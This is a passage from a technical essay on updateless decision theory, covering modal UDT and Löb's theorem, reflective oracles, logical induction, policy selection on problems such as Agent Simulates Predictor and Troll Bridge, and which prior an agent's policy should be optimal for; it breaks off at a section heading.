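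A program that knows its own source code can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". The program looks for a proof of S in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If it finds one, it takes the five, because $5 is better than $0. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

1. Suppose PA proves S. The program then takes the five and gets $5.
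2. The program doesn't take the ten, so "if I take the ten, I get $0" is true. S is therefore true as well.
3. PA is strong enough to follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S.

The program finds the proof and takes the five. Everything it has proved is true, because the harmful statement about the ten holds for a program that doesn't take the ten.

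A program that acts on the first complete set of such statements it proves might find S before it proves that taking the ten yields $10, even though nobody would deliberately write it to look for S first.

Modal UDT avoids this by going through the outcomes from best to worst. It is a version of updateless decision theory written in provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. For each outcome, Modal UDT looks for an action that provably leads to it, and it takes the first such action it finds. If no action provably leads to any outcome, it takes a default action.

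In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT first looks for a way to get $10. PA can't prove that taking the five yields $10, because the program would then take the five and get $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA can prove that taking the ten yields $10, so modal UDT takes the ten before it looks for a way to get $5.

### What modal UDT guarantees

Benja Fallenstein's optimality result, which *A primer on provability logic* dates to November 2014, covers problems with finitely many actions and ranked outcomes, all described by formulas of provability logic. The problem must also be provably extensional, meaning PA proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs from PA and φ together, gets the best outcome any agent can get.

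The proof builds φ by listing the outcome each action leads to. With this list as an axiom, modal UDT can prove that the best action leads to the best outcome. Its search can't stop at a false statement that some action leads to something better, because PA and φ together prove only true statements.

The theorem confirms that the search works once the agent has the right information, but φ is essentially the table of values that a textbook problem supplies. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a version that relies less on being given this information. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory of the same logical kind if modal UDT's axioms can prove which action the rival takes and what it gets. A further simplification, credited there to Benja and Marcello, replaces the special axioms with a sufficiently strong assumption that PA is consistent. This assumption doesn't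 mention the problem, though the strength required depends on it.

No fixed theory can do best on every extensional problem. For any theory, one can write a problem that computes what the theory would do and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else. The theory gets the second-best outcome, while a very simple agent gets the best. This doesn't contradict Fallenstein's result, because modal UDT with stronger axioms counts as a different theory.

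Fallenstein found a greater obstacle by changing the five-and-ten problem slightly. Taking the five still pays $5. Taking the ten pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, in which case it pays $0. An agent that takes the ten without thinking gets $10, but modal UDT using PA takes the five.

The argument again uses Löb's theorem, this time applied to H, the statement "if I take the ten, I get $0".

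1. PA easily proves that taking the five yields $5, so the search ends there at the latest. The agent takes the ten only if it has already proved that the ten yields $10 or $5.
2. Suppose PA also proves H. If the agent takes the ten, PA has proved that the ten yields two different amounts, and it follows that PA proves the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. By the rules of the problem, the ten then pays $0. So if PA proves H, H is true.
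4. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.
5. With H proved, taking the ten would make PA prove that the agent doesn't take it. PA proves no falsehoods, so the agent takes the five.

Any agent that takes the ten would get $10, since PA never proves a falsehood. But PA can't prove this about itself, so the problem isn't provably extensional and the theorem doesn't apply. The argument covers only an agent that uses PA, though one can write a matching problem for stronger axioms.

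The agent can't easily detect this failure. It proves that taking the five leads to $5 and taking the ten leads to $0, and it proves no other outcome for either. By its own test, it has complete information and chooses correctly. Another safeguard, called "playing chicken", makes an agent take any action that it proves it won't take. Since PA is sound, no such proof exists, so every action is consistent with PA. But the agent then takes the ten only in hypothetical cases where PA "proves" that it doesn't, and those are exactly the cases where this problem pays nothing.

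### When the world responds to the computation

So far, agents with the same policy have always received the same payoff, even if a program could not compute it. In some worlds, though, the payoff also depends on how an agent reaches its choice.

Suppose a machine pays an agent $100 if PA proves that the agent presses button 1. One agent always presses button 1, so PA proves this and the agent gets $100. Another agent presses button 1 if PA is consistent and button 2 if it is not. PA is consistent, so this agent also presses button 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove which button this agent presses, and the agent gets nothing. Both agents have the same policy but get different payoffs, so the policy has no single value.

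A second machine pays if PA proves that the agent presses button 2. It is easy to build an agent that wins at either machine alone, but no theory that, like modal UDT, chooses based on what PA proves about its problem can win at both. If one did, PA would prove that it presses different buttons at the two machines. PA also proves that if PA were inconsistent, the theory would press the same button at both, because an inconsistent PA proves everything and the theory would find the same proofs at each machine. PA would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

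The same thing can happen with just a charge for time. For example, an examiner pays $10 for the correct answer to a long sum and $6 for a blank sheet, and charges $1 for each second of computing.

| Agent | What it hands in | Computing time | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the sum | Correct answer | 7 seconds | $3 |
| Has the answer stored | Correct answer | None | $10 |
| Leaves the sheet blank | Blank sheet | None | $6 |

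If we ignore the charge, answering correctly is the best policy. But a designer who doesn't know the answer can't build the agent that has it stored, so the best agent the designer can build doesn't follow that policy and leaves the sheet blank instead.

The guarantee also applies to a finite list of programs, so the designer can rank those instead of policies. An agent can't always do this ranking for itself. If comparing the options takes it two seconds, it leaves the sheet blank and receives $4 instead of the $6 it would have received without comparing. The fairness assumptions in Demski's theorems about self-modification exclude such cases.

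### A prior with room for the agent

The prior may not cover the actual world, even if we know the value of every policy in every world it does cover. A Bayesian agent typically predicts with a mixture, which adds up the predictions of many possible worlds, each multiplied by its prior weight. If the actual world has a positive weight w, the mixture gives any series of observations at least w times the probability that the actual world gives it, so the agent's predictions can't remain badly wrong forever. If the weight is zero, this guarantee no longer holds.

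The required property, which game theorists call a grain of truth, is that each player's prior gives positive probability to the other players' actual policies. Leike and colleagues explain that if players in an infinitely repeated game have such priors and act optimally given their beliefs, they approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount, ε, by switching policies.

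It is hard to find a class of policies that meets this condition. Leike and colleagues describe a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other defects, and then defects forever. If each player believes the other has a policy of this kind, the best response is always in the same class. But if they also allow for tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may be outside the class. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, because it must take account of all of them and then find the best response.

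This can defeat a computable agent whose prior covers only computable worlds. Suppose the agent predicts a series of bits using a computable mixture over a list of such worlds. Another machine, also computable, runs the same calculation and always outputs the bit that the mixture considers less likely, choosing 0 in a tie. If the mixture gave this machine a weight of 1/1,000, it would give the machine's first ten bits a probability of at least 1/1,000. But each bit has a probability of at most 1/2 given the ones before, so the ten bits together have a probability of at most 1/1,024. The machine therefore can't have a weight of 1/1,000, and a long enough series of bits rules out any other positive weight in the same way.

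That machine could be an opponent in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. A world that contains the agent, or a good model of it, must be able to carry out the agent's reasoning, so an embedded agent's prior is most likely to leave out the worlds that matter most to it. For example, AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those environments contains AIXI.

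### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may not be able to settle by itself. Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer yes if it does, and no if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. In the remaining cases, where the probability of 1 is exactly p or the program might never finish, the oracle may answer at random.

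This freedom prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would fail in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

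Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. An ordinary program can produce approximations that converge to the oracle's answers, though we can't tell when they are close enough. At stage k, the program considers possible answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps, rejects sets of answers that contradict the results, and extends one of the remaining sets.

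With the oracle, an agent can be part of the worlds it considers. The class of worlds consists of every environment that a program with the oracle can compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that for every lower semicomputable prior over this class, a program with the oracle can also compute an optimal policy. (A prior is lower semicomputable if a program can approach each of its probabilities from below.) The class therefore includes worlds that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, and each agent has a grain of truth.

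An agent whose prior wrongly makes an option seem disastrous can keep avoiding that option even if the prior contains a grain of truth. For unknown environments, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a time, and then picks again. This randomness makes the agent explore by departing from the policy that is best under its prior, and players who explore this way approach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

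The 2016 work concentrated on Thompson sampling in unknown games. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that it had therefore not fully correctly stated or proved a solution to the original problem, which concerned Bayesian players in a known game. They supply that solution. Their class contains every computable strategy and optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class, and Bayesian players in a known, infinitely repeated game approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players need not give the actual environment a positive weight by itself, as long as every event they give zero probability also has zero probability in that environment. For unknown games, the proof requires a positive weight and again uses Thompson sampling. All the strategies are limit-computable.

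Wyeth and colleagues also use the oracle to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. It belongs to the Self-AIXI family of agents, which are uncertain about their own policy as well as their environment. Such an agent looks only one step ahead and chooses the action that seems best given how it expects to act afterwards.

### Treating actions as part of the data

A more direct approach is to use a single prior for the agent's whole history, including its own actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) analyses such an agent, called joint AIXI. The original AIXI is like a video game player who affects the game by pressing buttons but does not expect the game to explain why they press them. Joint AIXI looks for one rule that explains both its actions and its percepts.

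Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a simple environment in which each percept is a copy of the agent's last action. AIXI's prior gives this environment some positive weight, so the probability it gives to an unbroken series of correct copies never falls below that weight. Joint AIXI's probability for the same series falls to zero for some sequences of actions. When joint AIXI updates, it favours hypotheses that also predicted its actions well, which makes its reasoning a kind of evidential decision theory. If the actions follow no computable pattern, a hypothesis can predict every percept correctly and still lose weight because it predicted the actions poorly.

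This result requires someone to choose the actions adversarially. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence on its own, and Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also find a partial remedy, which is to rescale the predictions to remove the probability that Joint AIXI's prior gives to the history stopping. Whatever the agent does, the rescaled predictions approach certainty in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts. It is an open question whether anything similar holds in environments that involve chance.

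*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that joint AIXI may also fall outside its own prior. Its beliefs about whole histories are lower semicomputable, but its predictions of percepts given actions are not, and its policy probably isn't either. If joint AIXI interacts with an environment from the class it considers, the resulting history may not follow any distribution in its prior. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective oracles as the better approach, since an agent that uses one can include itself among its hypotheses. The main limitation of this approach is that the agent is still computationally unbounded.

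A reflective oracle gives an agent consistent beliefs about a world that contains it, but the designer must still decide what the agent should assume about the rest of the world when it considers a policy. In the work on games, each player holds the others' policies fixed and looks for the best response. In the earlier example, two copies could each give up $1 to get the other $10, and both gave because each treated its own choice as evidence about the other's. Copies that hold each other's choices fixed both keep their dollar. The two kinds of agent could share an oracle and a prior and still disagree about V. Choosing the policy with the highest value is trivial for either agent only after its designer has decided how to construct V.

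## Can a policy be best by a prior over mathematical facts?

Most of the priors so far covered things an agent can't work out by thinking alone, such as how a coin landed or whether it will rain. But agents are also uncertain about mathematics. You may know exactly how a program works and still not know its output, because you haven't had time to run it. If a policy's outcome depends on that output, you need probabilities for mathematical statements before you can calculate V.

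### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid had it been even. Omega didn't know the digit when it made this arrangement. It now tells you that the digit is even and asks for the money.

You have never calculated the digit, so you might give each parity a probability of 0.5. Paying is then worth $4,950, as with the coin. But unlike the coin, which could have landed the other way, an even digit of pi could never have been odd.

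The laws of probability don't allow you to assign 0.5 here. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the digits of pi. If a certain digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. You must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent whose probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey all such laws, is certain of everything its axioms imply, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

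A coherent prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the digit being even. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the prior-optimal policy is to refuse. The guarantee holds, but an agent that already knew the digit would make the same choice. For a fact of this kind, choosing by a coherent prior gives the same result as choosing after updating.

A coherent prior can still be uncertain about statements that the axioms leave undecided, but that uncertainty doesn't help. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that failed because it treated uncertainty about which logical theory is true as uncertainty about what a computation will output. Every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic gives the same trillionth digit of pi, so a coherent prior over such theories is certain of that digit.

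For paying to be the best policy, the prior must leave the digit uncertain, so it can't be fully coherent. Earlier writers suggested applying the law only once the agent has proved that A implies B. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, this doesn't specify which probabilities the agent should use before it finds the proof. Wei Dai left the same gap in updateless decision theory by assuming that the agent's "mathematical intuition" would supply these probabilities.

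### Logical induction

A logical inductor fills this gap with a sequence of belief states, P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. A program can compute every state. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, each state is a finite list of sentences with their probabilities, and any sentence not on the list gets probability 0. A slower process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The inductor should form good beliefs about mathematical statements well before their proofs appear.

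Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices. On day n, anyone can buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at the price Pₙ(φ), and a share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a rule that decides what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. A trader's holdings on day n have a value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days and labellings, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no trader that plans its trades in polynomial time can exploit it.

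Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. After that, every share it holds is worth $1, and each new share still costs 50 cents, so its total gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit. This sequence of prices is therefore not a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B separately, a trader can buy ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, spending $5 on holdings worth at least $10.

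To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. This guarantees that, for any given trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading. Their program combines traders into one large trader, adding more each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader has no profitable strategy. Continuity also deals with paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at 49 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50, no price would be stable.

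Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities converge to a coherent limit and that the inductor learns patterns ahead of the proofs. If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, the probability that Pₙ gives to the nth theorem approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by day n. When statements follow no pattern that an efficient program can find, the probabilities match the frequencies. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor gives about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. The same holds for the other digits, so each parity gets about 0.5, the probability used in the argument for paying Omega.

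But being impossible to exploit is a property of the whole sequence of belief states. Traders can make only a limited profit in finitely many days, so we could replace the first million with nonsense and still have a logical inductor. The criterion therefore doesn't guarantee that the beliefs at any single stage are a good prior. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it wastes resources, may converge very slowly and has no way to choose which questions to work on.

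### Which stage should be the prior?

Suppose the trillionth digit is even, and we score the two policies using an inductor's probabilities at different stages as it gradually works this out. Refusing is worth $0 at every stage.

| Stage | Probability that the digit is odd | Value of paying | Best policy by that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | $4,950 | Pay |
| Later | 0.1 | $910 | Pay |
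| Later still | 0.001 | −$89.90 | Refuse |
| Nearly certain | 0.0001 | −$98.99 | Refuse |

As with the coin, the better policy changes at a probability of 1/101. The guarantee applies to every row, since at each stage one of the two policies has the higher value, but it doesn't determine which row the agent should use.

The obvious time to fix a prior over a coin toss is before the toss. The digit has no such moment because its value never changes. Only how much the agent has worked out changes, so choosing when to fix the prior means choosing how much of the agent's thinking to include in it.

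A stage can be too early to be useful. If sentences about the trillionth digit are not yet on its list, it gives both parities probability 0, and both policies have value 0. A slightly later stage may give probability 0.5 to "the digit is even" and 0.995 to a differently worded sentence with the same meaning. Paying would then be worth $4,950 under the first wording and −$49.50 under the second. One can still pick the highest number on a list, but V no longer gives each policy a single value unless someone also fixes the wording. Early stages may also give ordinary policies the wrong values, because their probabilities don't yet reflect patterns that would make some of those policies obviously bad.

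A late stage avoids these mistakes, but it has in effect already updated on the digit. Calculating the digit yourself has the same effect on V as learning how the coin landed.

Finding the best policy according to an early stage also takes mathematical work. Suppose an agent uses stage 100 as its prior. It must find the policy with the highest value according to P₁₀₀, which may take far longer than computing P₁₀₀. The agent might calculate the digit of pi during that search, and it would then have to score policies without using the result.

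### Agent Simulates Predictor

An agent can also lose by working out too much about another program. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem associated with Gary Drescher, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent knows the predictor's program, so the predictor's output is a mathematical fact that the agent can calculate before choosing.

Suppose the agent and the predictor use the same logical inductor, but the agent can run it to stage 1,000,000 and the predictor only to stage 1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box. The transparent box holds $1,000.

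If the agent acts on its latest beliefs, it calculates the prediction and so learns what is in the closed box. It then takes both boxes, because doing so gets it an extra $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but over a series of similar problems it learns that this agent always takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that can't calculate the prediction could treat its own choice as evidence about the closed box, take only that box, and get $1,000,000.

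*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) has the stronger agent choose its policy early, say at stage 100, so that the predictor can repeat the choice and see which policy the agent chose. At that stage, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but it can tell that choosing to take one box will make the predictor expect one-boxing. It therefore chooses that policy and keeps to it after calculating the prediction. With a cutoff of exactly 95%, it can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, for an average payoff of about $1,000,050.

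### Letting an early stage choose

Demski applies the same method to decision problems in general. Before reaching stage n, an agent chooses a policy at a much earlier stage, f(n). The policy is a program that takes the later belief state Pₙ as input and returns an action. The agent then continues to stage n and runs the program on Pₙ. The early belief state serves as the prior, and the later one counts as an observation.

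In most problems, the early stage can choose the program "take the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ". Logical inductors learn to expect their later beliefs to be more accurate than their current ones, so the early stage can value this program without knowing which action it will take. The early stage has reason to choose a different program when a predictor responds to how the agent uses its knowledge.

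The early stage must still compare the programs reliably. Demski adds programs to the list gradually, so that it eventually includes the best one. If the list grew too fast, most of the value estimates at any stage would be poor, and the program with the highest estimate would often be one the inductor had overrated. If the list grows slowly enough, traders can profit by betting against top-rated programs whose estimates are too high, which brings those estimates down.

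In the digit-of-pi mugging, an agent using this method pays if the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n), and refuses if it can already calculate by then that the digit is even. If f grows more slowly, the agent can calculate fewer digits by stage f(n), so it pays in more cases. But it also chooses its policy at an earlier stage, when it knows less, so it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski thinks this trade-off is real, because an agent has to take crazier possibilities seriously if it is to pay when the digit is easier to calculate. The method doesn't specify how fast f should grow, and Demski calls it "just a dirty trick" that offers little insight.

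One commenter suggested letting a still earlier stage decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much but also give more power to a stage that makes silly decisions. A stage is too early if it has updated on too little information, and too late if it has updated on too much. Soto concludes that no general rule can avoid both mistakes unless the agent already knows which information it wants to update on. It can know this only if it has thought about the question at length, and so updated, or if it started with a lucky prior.

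In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto agrees that updateless choice is exactly right for someone who only wants to maximize expected value under a given prior. He still expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because bad early beliefs can trap them.

Changing f doesn't help in a problem called Troll Bridge. Demski's agent occasionally tries a policy at random, which stops it from believing forever that some untried option is terrible. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, but lets the agent cross safely for any other reason. The argument that the agent won't cross uses Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem.

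1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to disaster.
2. A sufficiently advanced agent then believes that crossing is bad, so it crosses only as an experiment.
3. The troll blows up the bridge during experiments, so crossing does lead to disaster.
4. The agent can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to disaster.

The agent therefore crosses the bridge only when experimenting, and each experiment seems to confirm that crossing is dangerous. A slower f only delays this, because the early stage eventually becomes advanced enough to find the proof. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and one commenter doubted that it works.

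### Why the logical case is harder

Garrabrant (2017), in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, explains why these difficulties don't arise with coins. In the standard models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the start and later learns only empirical facts, so it is as capable when it chooses the policy as it will ever be. It can choose a table that lists an action for each observation and understand the table fully. Its later selves only have to look up their actions.

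When the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves are more capable than the one that chose the policy. The early agent can't write a table covering every mathematical fact it might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program and let that program think. Garrabrant compares this to a limited agent directing a more powerful one, such as a person designing an AI. The early agent needs the later one to pursue the early agent's aims, using abilities the early agent doesn't understand.

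Garrabrant's comparison explains the difficulty but doesn't remove it. Demski's method chooses the program once, and that program may not be clever enough to look for a better one. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy as it learns without undermining its earlier choices, but doubts that this method will lead to one. Demski and colleagues' 2025 theorems on self-modification cover several versions of updateless decision theory but don't establish which stage of an agent's mathematical thinking should supply its prior. Wei Dai, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists logical updatelessness as an open problem because it is unclear how to make even the most obvious version work.

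### Asking an early stage new questions

An agent that uses an early stage as its prior will later meet questions to which that stage assigned no probability, so it needs a way to work out what the stage would have assigned. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (Diffractor, 2024) proposes replacing the stage's finite list of probabilities with a procedure that can answer new questions. The post is part of the *UDT1.01* sequence, which tries to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power.

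Answering a question takes computation, so the early stage might turn into a later one. Diffractor allows the early stage to compute for a time proportional to the length of the question. If that meant about a second for each digit in the position's number, the stage would have about 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of pi and 15 for the quadrillionth. The agent could understand the question in that time but could not come close to calculating the answer, so it would still pay Omega.

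The rule also gives reasonable answers in easy cases. If Omega uses the parity of 206,892,346 instead of a digit of pi, the agent can see at once that the number is even, so it keeps its money. If Omega asks about the billionth digit but spends months describing its position as "1 + 1 + 1 + …", the agent has time to calculate the digit while Omega is talking and can refuse if it is even. An agent's answer can therefore depend on how Omega phrases the question, which is a weakness of the rule.

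An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions this way. Traders may base their orders for one sentence on the prices of many others, so the inductor has to compute all of a day's prices together. It must also keep each trader within its budget, which is difficult when a trader could bet on infinitely many sentences.

Diffractor's solution is to imagine a hotel with infinitely many floors and put every sentence of length n on floor n. Traders betting on a floor may use only that day's or earlier prices from that floor or lower ones. The inductor can therefore price a sentence by solving finitely many finite problems, starting at the bottom. Each trader carries money up from the ground floor and decides on each floor how much to spend, how much to leave there, and how much to take up. It can't spend more on a floor than it brought up or left there earlier, so nobody has to check its bets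 on all the floors above.

This structure allows the inductor to reconstruct what an early stage would have believed about a much longer sentence, but it has several drawbacks. Traders can't use the price of a long sentence to correct the price of a short one. An early stage might therefore predict that a policy will go badly, correctly predict, when queried about a specific case, that it would go well, and still be unable to revise its original estimate. Traders can also make it look as if an action will affect the agent's utility while risking little money, which can lock in bad decisions. Diffractor suggests using auctions to make such claims expensive, but has not worked out how.

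Beliefs about very long sentences cause a further problem. If a trader keeps moving all its money to longer and longer sentences without spending any, it may never get the money back. If it leaves enough behind to avoid this, it has almost nothing to spend on sentences beyond some length, and a more patient trader can set bad prices there. Diffractor expects that on day n the inductor can price sentences well up to any fixed multiple of n in length. To price much longer sentences well, traders would have to tie up their money for so long that they could enforce good prices only on rare days.

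Diffractor therefore concludes that an agent must plan for its early beliefs about extremely distant questions to be "total garbage". When such a question comes up, the agent should consult a later version of itself. But then no single early stage serves as the prior for all its decisions.

### Do impossible branches matter?

Even with a reliable early stage, it may seem strange to give up $100 for the sake of a branch that was never possible. The argument for paying is that an agent would want to bind itself to pay before it had calculated the digit. Diffractor adds that if an agent stopped paying as it learned more digits of pi, it would do worse as it became smarter, and an agent should never have reason to wish it were less intelligent.

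Few people would accept this for every digit. Almost anyone would refuse to pay Omega if the offer depended on the third digit of pi, which is 4. Demski finds the argument for paying compelling for very distant digits, but less so for digits closer to the beginning. This fits the idea that the prior is a stage of the agent's thinking, since there is hardly any stage at which an educated person understands the offer but is unsure of the third digit.

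One reader of Diffractor's post thought that the difficulty of the calculation was irrelevant. What matters, in this reader's view, is whether you trust Omega not to have done the calculation beforehand, and whether Omega would really have paid. Suppose you give probability s to Omega having chosen the digit without knowing its parity. Otherwise, Omega deliberately picked an even digit to get your money. Paying is then worth

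4,950s − 100(1 − s) = 5,050s − 100

This is positive if s is more than about 2%. An early digit makes it harder to believe that Omega is honest, because nearly everyone already knows that digit. But even someone certain of Omega's honesty can refuse to count a branch that mathematics rules out.

We can avoid impossible branches by considering many offers. Suppose Omega makes 1,000 offers, each using a different distant digit, and half of the digits are odd. An agent that always pays receives $10,000 500 times and loses $100 500 times, for a total gain of $4.95 million. All of these outcomes actually happen, and 0.5 is the proportion of odd digits. If Omega instead makes all 1,000 offers about the same even digit, an agent that always pays loses $100,000 and receives nothing. The argument from frequencies therefore supports paying when the offer belongs to a varied series, but someone facing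 a single offer can deny that it belongs to any series.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* instead considers how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega runs a copy of you and tells it that the digit is even. If you have time to calculate the digit, so does the copy. You can then adopt the policy of paying only if you calculate that the digit is odd, which would mean that you are the copy and Omega has lied to you. If the digit is odd, the copy pays and you receive $10,000. If it is even, you refuse and lose nothing. This policy is better than always paying, and it doesn't require you to care about an impossible branch.

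This doesn't work if Omega also changes the copy's calculation so that it comes out even. But a logical inductor contains traders that calculate digits in many ways, and some may use encryption or check their results for tampering. Suppose the digit is odd and two agents know this. Omega tries to work out what each would do if the digit were even by simulating it and altering every calculation of the digit it can find. It misses the first agent's calculations because they are well hidden. The simulated first agent still believes the digit is odd, so it expects a policy of paying to cost it nothing and adopts it. Omega finds the second agent's calculations, so the simulated second agent concludes that the digit is even and refuses to pay. The first agent receives $10,000 and the second receives nothing, although both have the same beliefs and choose policies in the same way.

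The post concludes that there is no definite fact about what would happen if the digit were different. On this view, an agent that pays is trying to control a computation that Omega runs, and does not need to value impossible worlds. This repeats Schwarz's objection to supposing that a mathematical fact were different, but applies it to the predictor as well as the agent.

The post also suggests that an agent should update on everything the predictor will hold fixed, like the practice tosses in the biased-coin mugging, and then choose the best policy for what remains. The supporting proof uses ordinary probabilities, so, as the post acknowledges, it doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors. For problems the rule does cover, the stage at which the agent should choose its policy depends on what the predictor holds fixed. An agent facing the digit-of-pi mugging would need to know which calculations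 Omega alters when it imagines a different digit, which the story doesn't specify.

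## Whose prior should the policy be best for?

An agent facing an ordinary coin toss has no digits to calculate, but it still needs a prior. The guarantee holds for any prior. The agent may have held many beliefs since it began, and the people who build or own it have their own beliefs.

### A maker and its agent

Suppose an engineer thinks Omega's coin is fair and builds an agent to deal with Omega for her. The agent ends up with a prior that gives heads a probability of only 0.005.

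| Policy | Value by the engineer's prior | Value by the agent's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | −$49.50 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

The agent refuses to pay, which is optimal by its own prior but forgoes an expected $4,950 by the engineer's. She could check every step of its reasoning without finding a mistake. If the agent is certain that the coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, practice tosses won't help, because no run of heads would change its estimate. The opposite mismatch would cost her much less. If she assigned heads a probability of 0.005 and the agent assigned it 0.5, the agent would pay, at an expected cost to her of $49.50.

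The engineer has a reason to give the agent her own prior, because no policy has a higher value by her prior than the one that is best by it. But an agent that already has a different prior has the same reason to choose the policy that is best by its own.

Her beliefs also change. Suppose she thinks on Sunday that the coin will be fair, learns on Monday that it landed tails, and finishes the agent on Tuesday. The agent should pay according to her Sunday beliefs but refuse according to her Tuesday beliefs. The rule "use the maker's prior" doesn't specify which of these to use. It also doesn't apply to people, who have no maker whose prior they could use.

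### First beliefs and reconstructed beliefs

An agent could instead use the beliefs it had when it first existed. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers commitments treated as if the agent had made them at that moment, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts about the universe. According to the post, an agent with limited computing power can't think through every possible commitment at birth, so it has to work out later which ones would have been valuable. Meacham's own theory in *Binding and Its Consequences* also evaluates plans by the agent's initial beliefs.

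This prior belongs to the agent and has a definite date, but that date can be accidental. If the engineer loads the result of the toss into the agent on Tuesday, its first beliefs already rule out heads, so it refuses to pay. If she switches it on a few days earlier, it may pay. First beliefs can also be very poor. A newborn child, for example, has none about coins. It helps to use the beliefs the agent has once it knows the basic facts, but someone must then decide which facts are basic.

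A third possibility is to reconstruct a prior later, by asking what the agent should have believed before it had any evidence. This suits Nesov's story, because you had never heard of Omega's arrangement before the toss and so had no earlier opinion about it. In reconstructing the prior, you can also use concepts that you lacked as a child.

It is hard to decide which knowledge to remove. Someone whom Omega asks for $100 can set aside the news that the coin landed tails, which returns her probability of heads to 0.5. But she also learned from experience that most coins are fair. If she sets that aside too, she might still choose 0.5 because a coin has two sides, or 0.005 because a stranger offering $10,000 seems likely to have rigged the toss. By then she already knows that choosing 0.005 will save her $100.

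### A prior that favours simple hypotheses

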